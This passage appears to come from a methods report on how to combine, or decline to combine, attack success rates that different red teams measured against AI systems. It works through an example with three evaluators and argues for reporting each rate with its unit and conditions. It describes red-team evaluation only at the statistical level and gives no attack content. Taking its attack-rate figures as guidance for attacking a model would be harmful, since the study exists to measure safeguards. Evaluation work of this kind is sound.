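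The study couldn't measure how much results vary when the same agent repeats the same task, because repeats were rare in the data. That variation is part of V(rest). Red teams could estimate it by rerunning some of their attacks.

An analyst may also want to find out why evaluators differ. Ma and colleagues tested whether the framework or the language model explained the differences between their configurations. The framework explained 64% of the variation in how strongly run length was associated with success, compared with 10% for the language model. But with 43 frameworks, even meaningless labels explain a lot of variation, and randomly shuffled framework labels still explained 33% on average. The real labels did clearly better than shuffled ones on only 7 of 13 measures. With three red teams, any predictor that has a different value for each team would fit perfectly, even if it had nothing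 to do with why the teams differ.

### When to pool

Pooling the rates makes sense if the evaluators use the same success criterion, unit and attack conditions, or can convert their results to match, and if nobody could have predicted whose rate would be highest. It also takes enough evaluators to estimate how much their rates vary. The multiplier in the t-based prediction interval falls from 12.7 with three evaluators to 3.2 with five and 2.3 with ten, so five is a bare minimum and ten is much better. The report should give the prediction interval and each evaluator's own rate beside the average.

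The evaluators should also decide in advance how wide a prediction interval they will accept. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a medical review that combined percentages on the log-odds scale, didn't pool results if the prediction interval was wider than 10%. A developer with a release limit of 10% could instead check whether the whole interval lies below that limit.

If the rates fail these conditions, only the differences between the two systems' rates can be pooled, and only if each evaluator tested both systems with the same goals, number of tries and judge. The judge's errors should also be similar for both systems when checked against human labels. If the evaluators disagree about which system is safer, their separate results are more informative than the average.

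In all other cases, including that of A, B and C, a report should print the rates side by side, each with its unit and conditions: 3% of A's 400 single attempts, 15% of B's 200 single attempts, and 45% of C's 100 goals within ten tries. The developer can then give most weight to the evaluator whose attacks most resemble those it expects. If it expects attackers who keep trying, C's 45% is more relevant than the pooled 14%.
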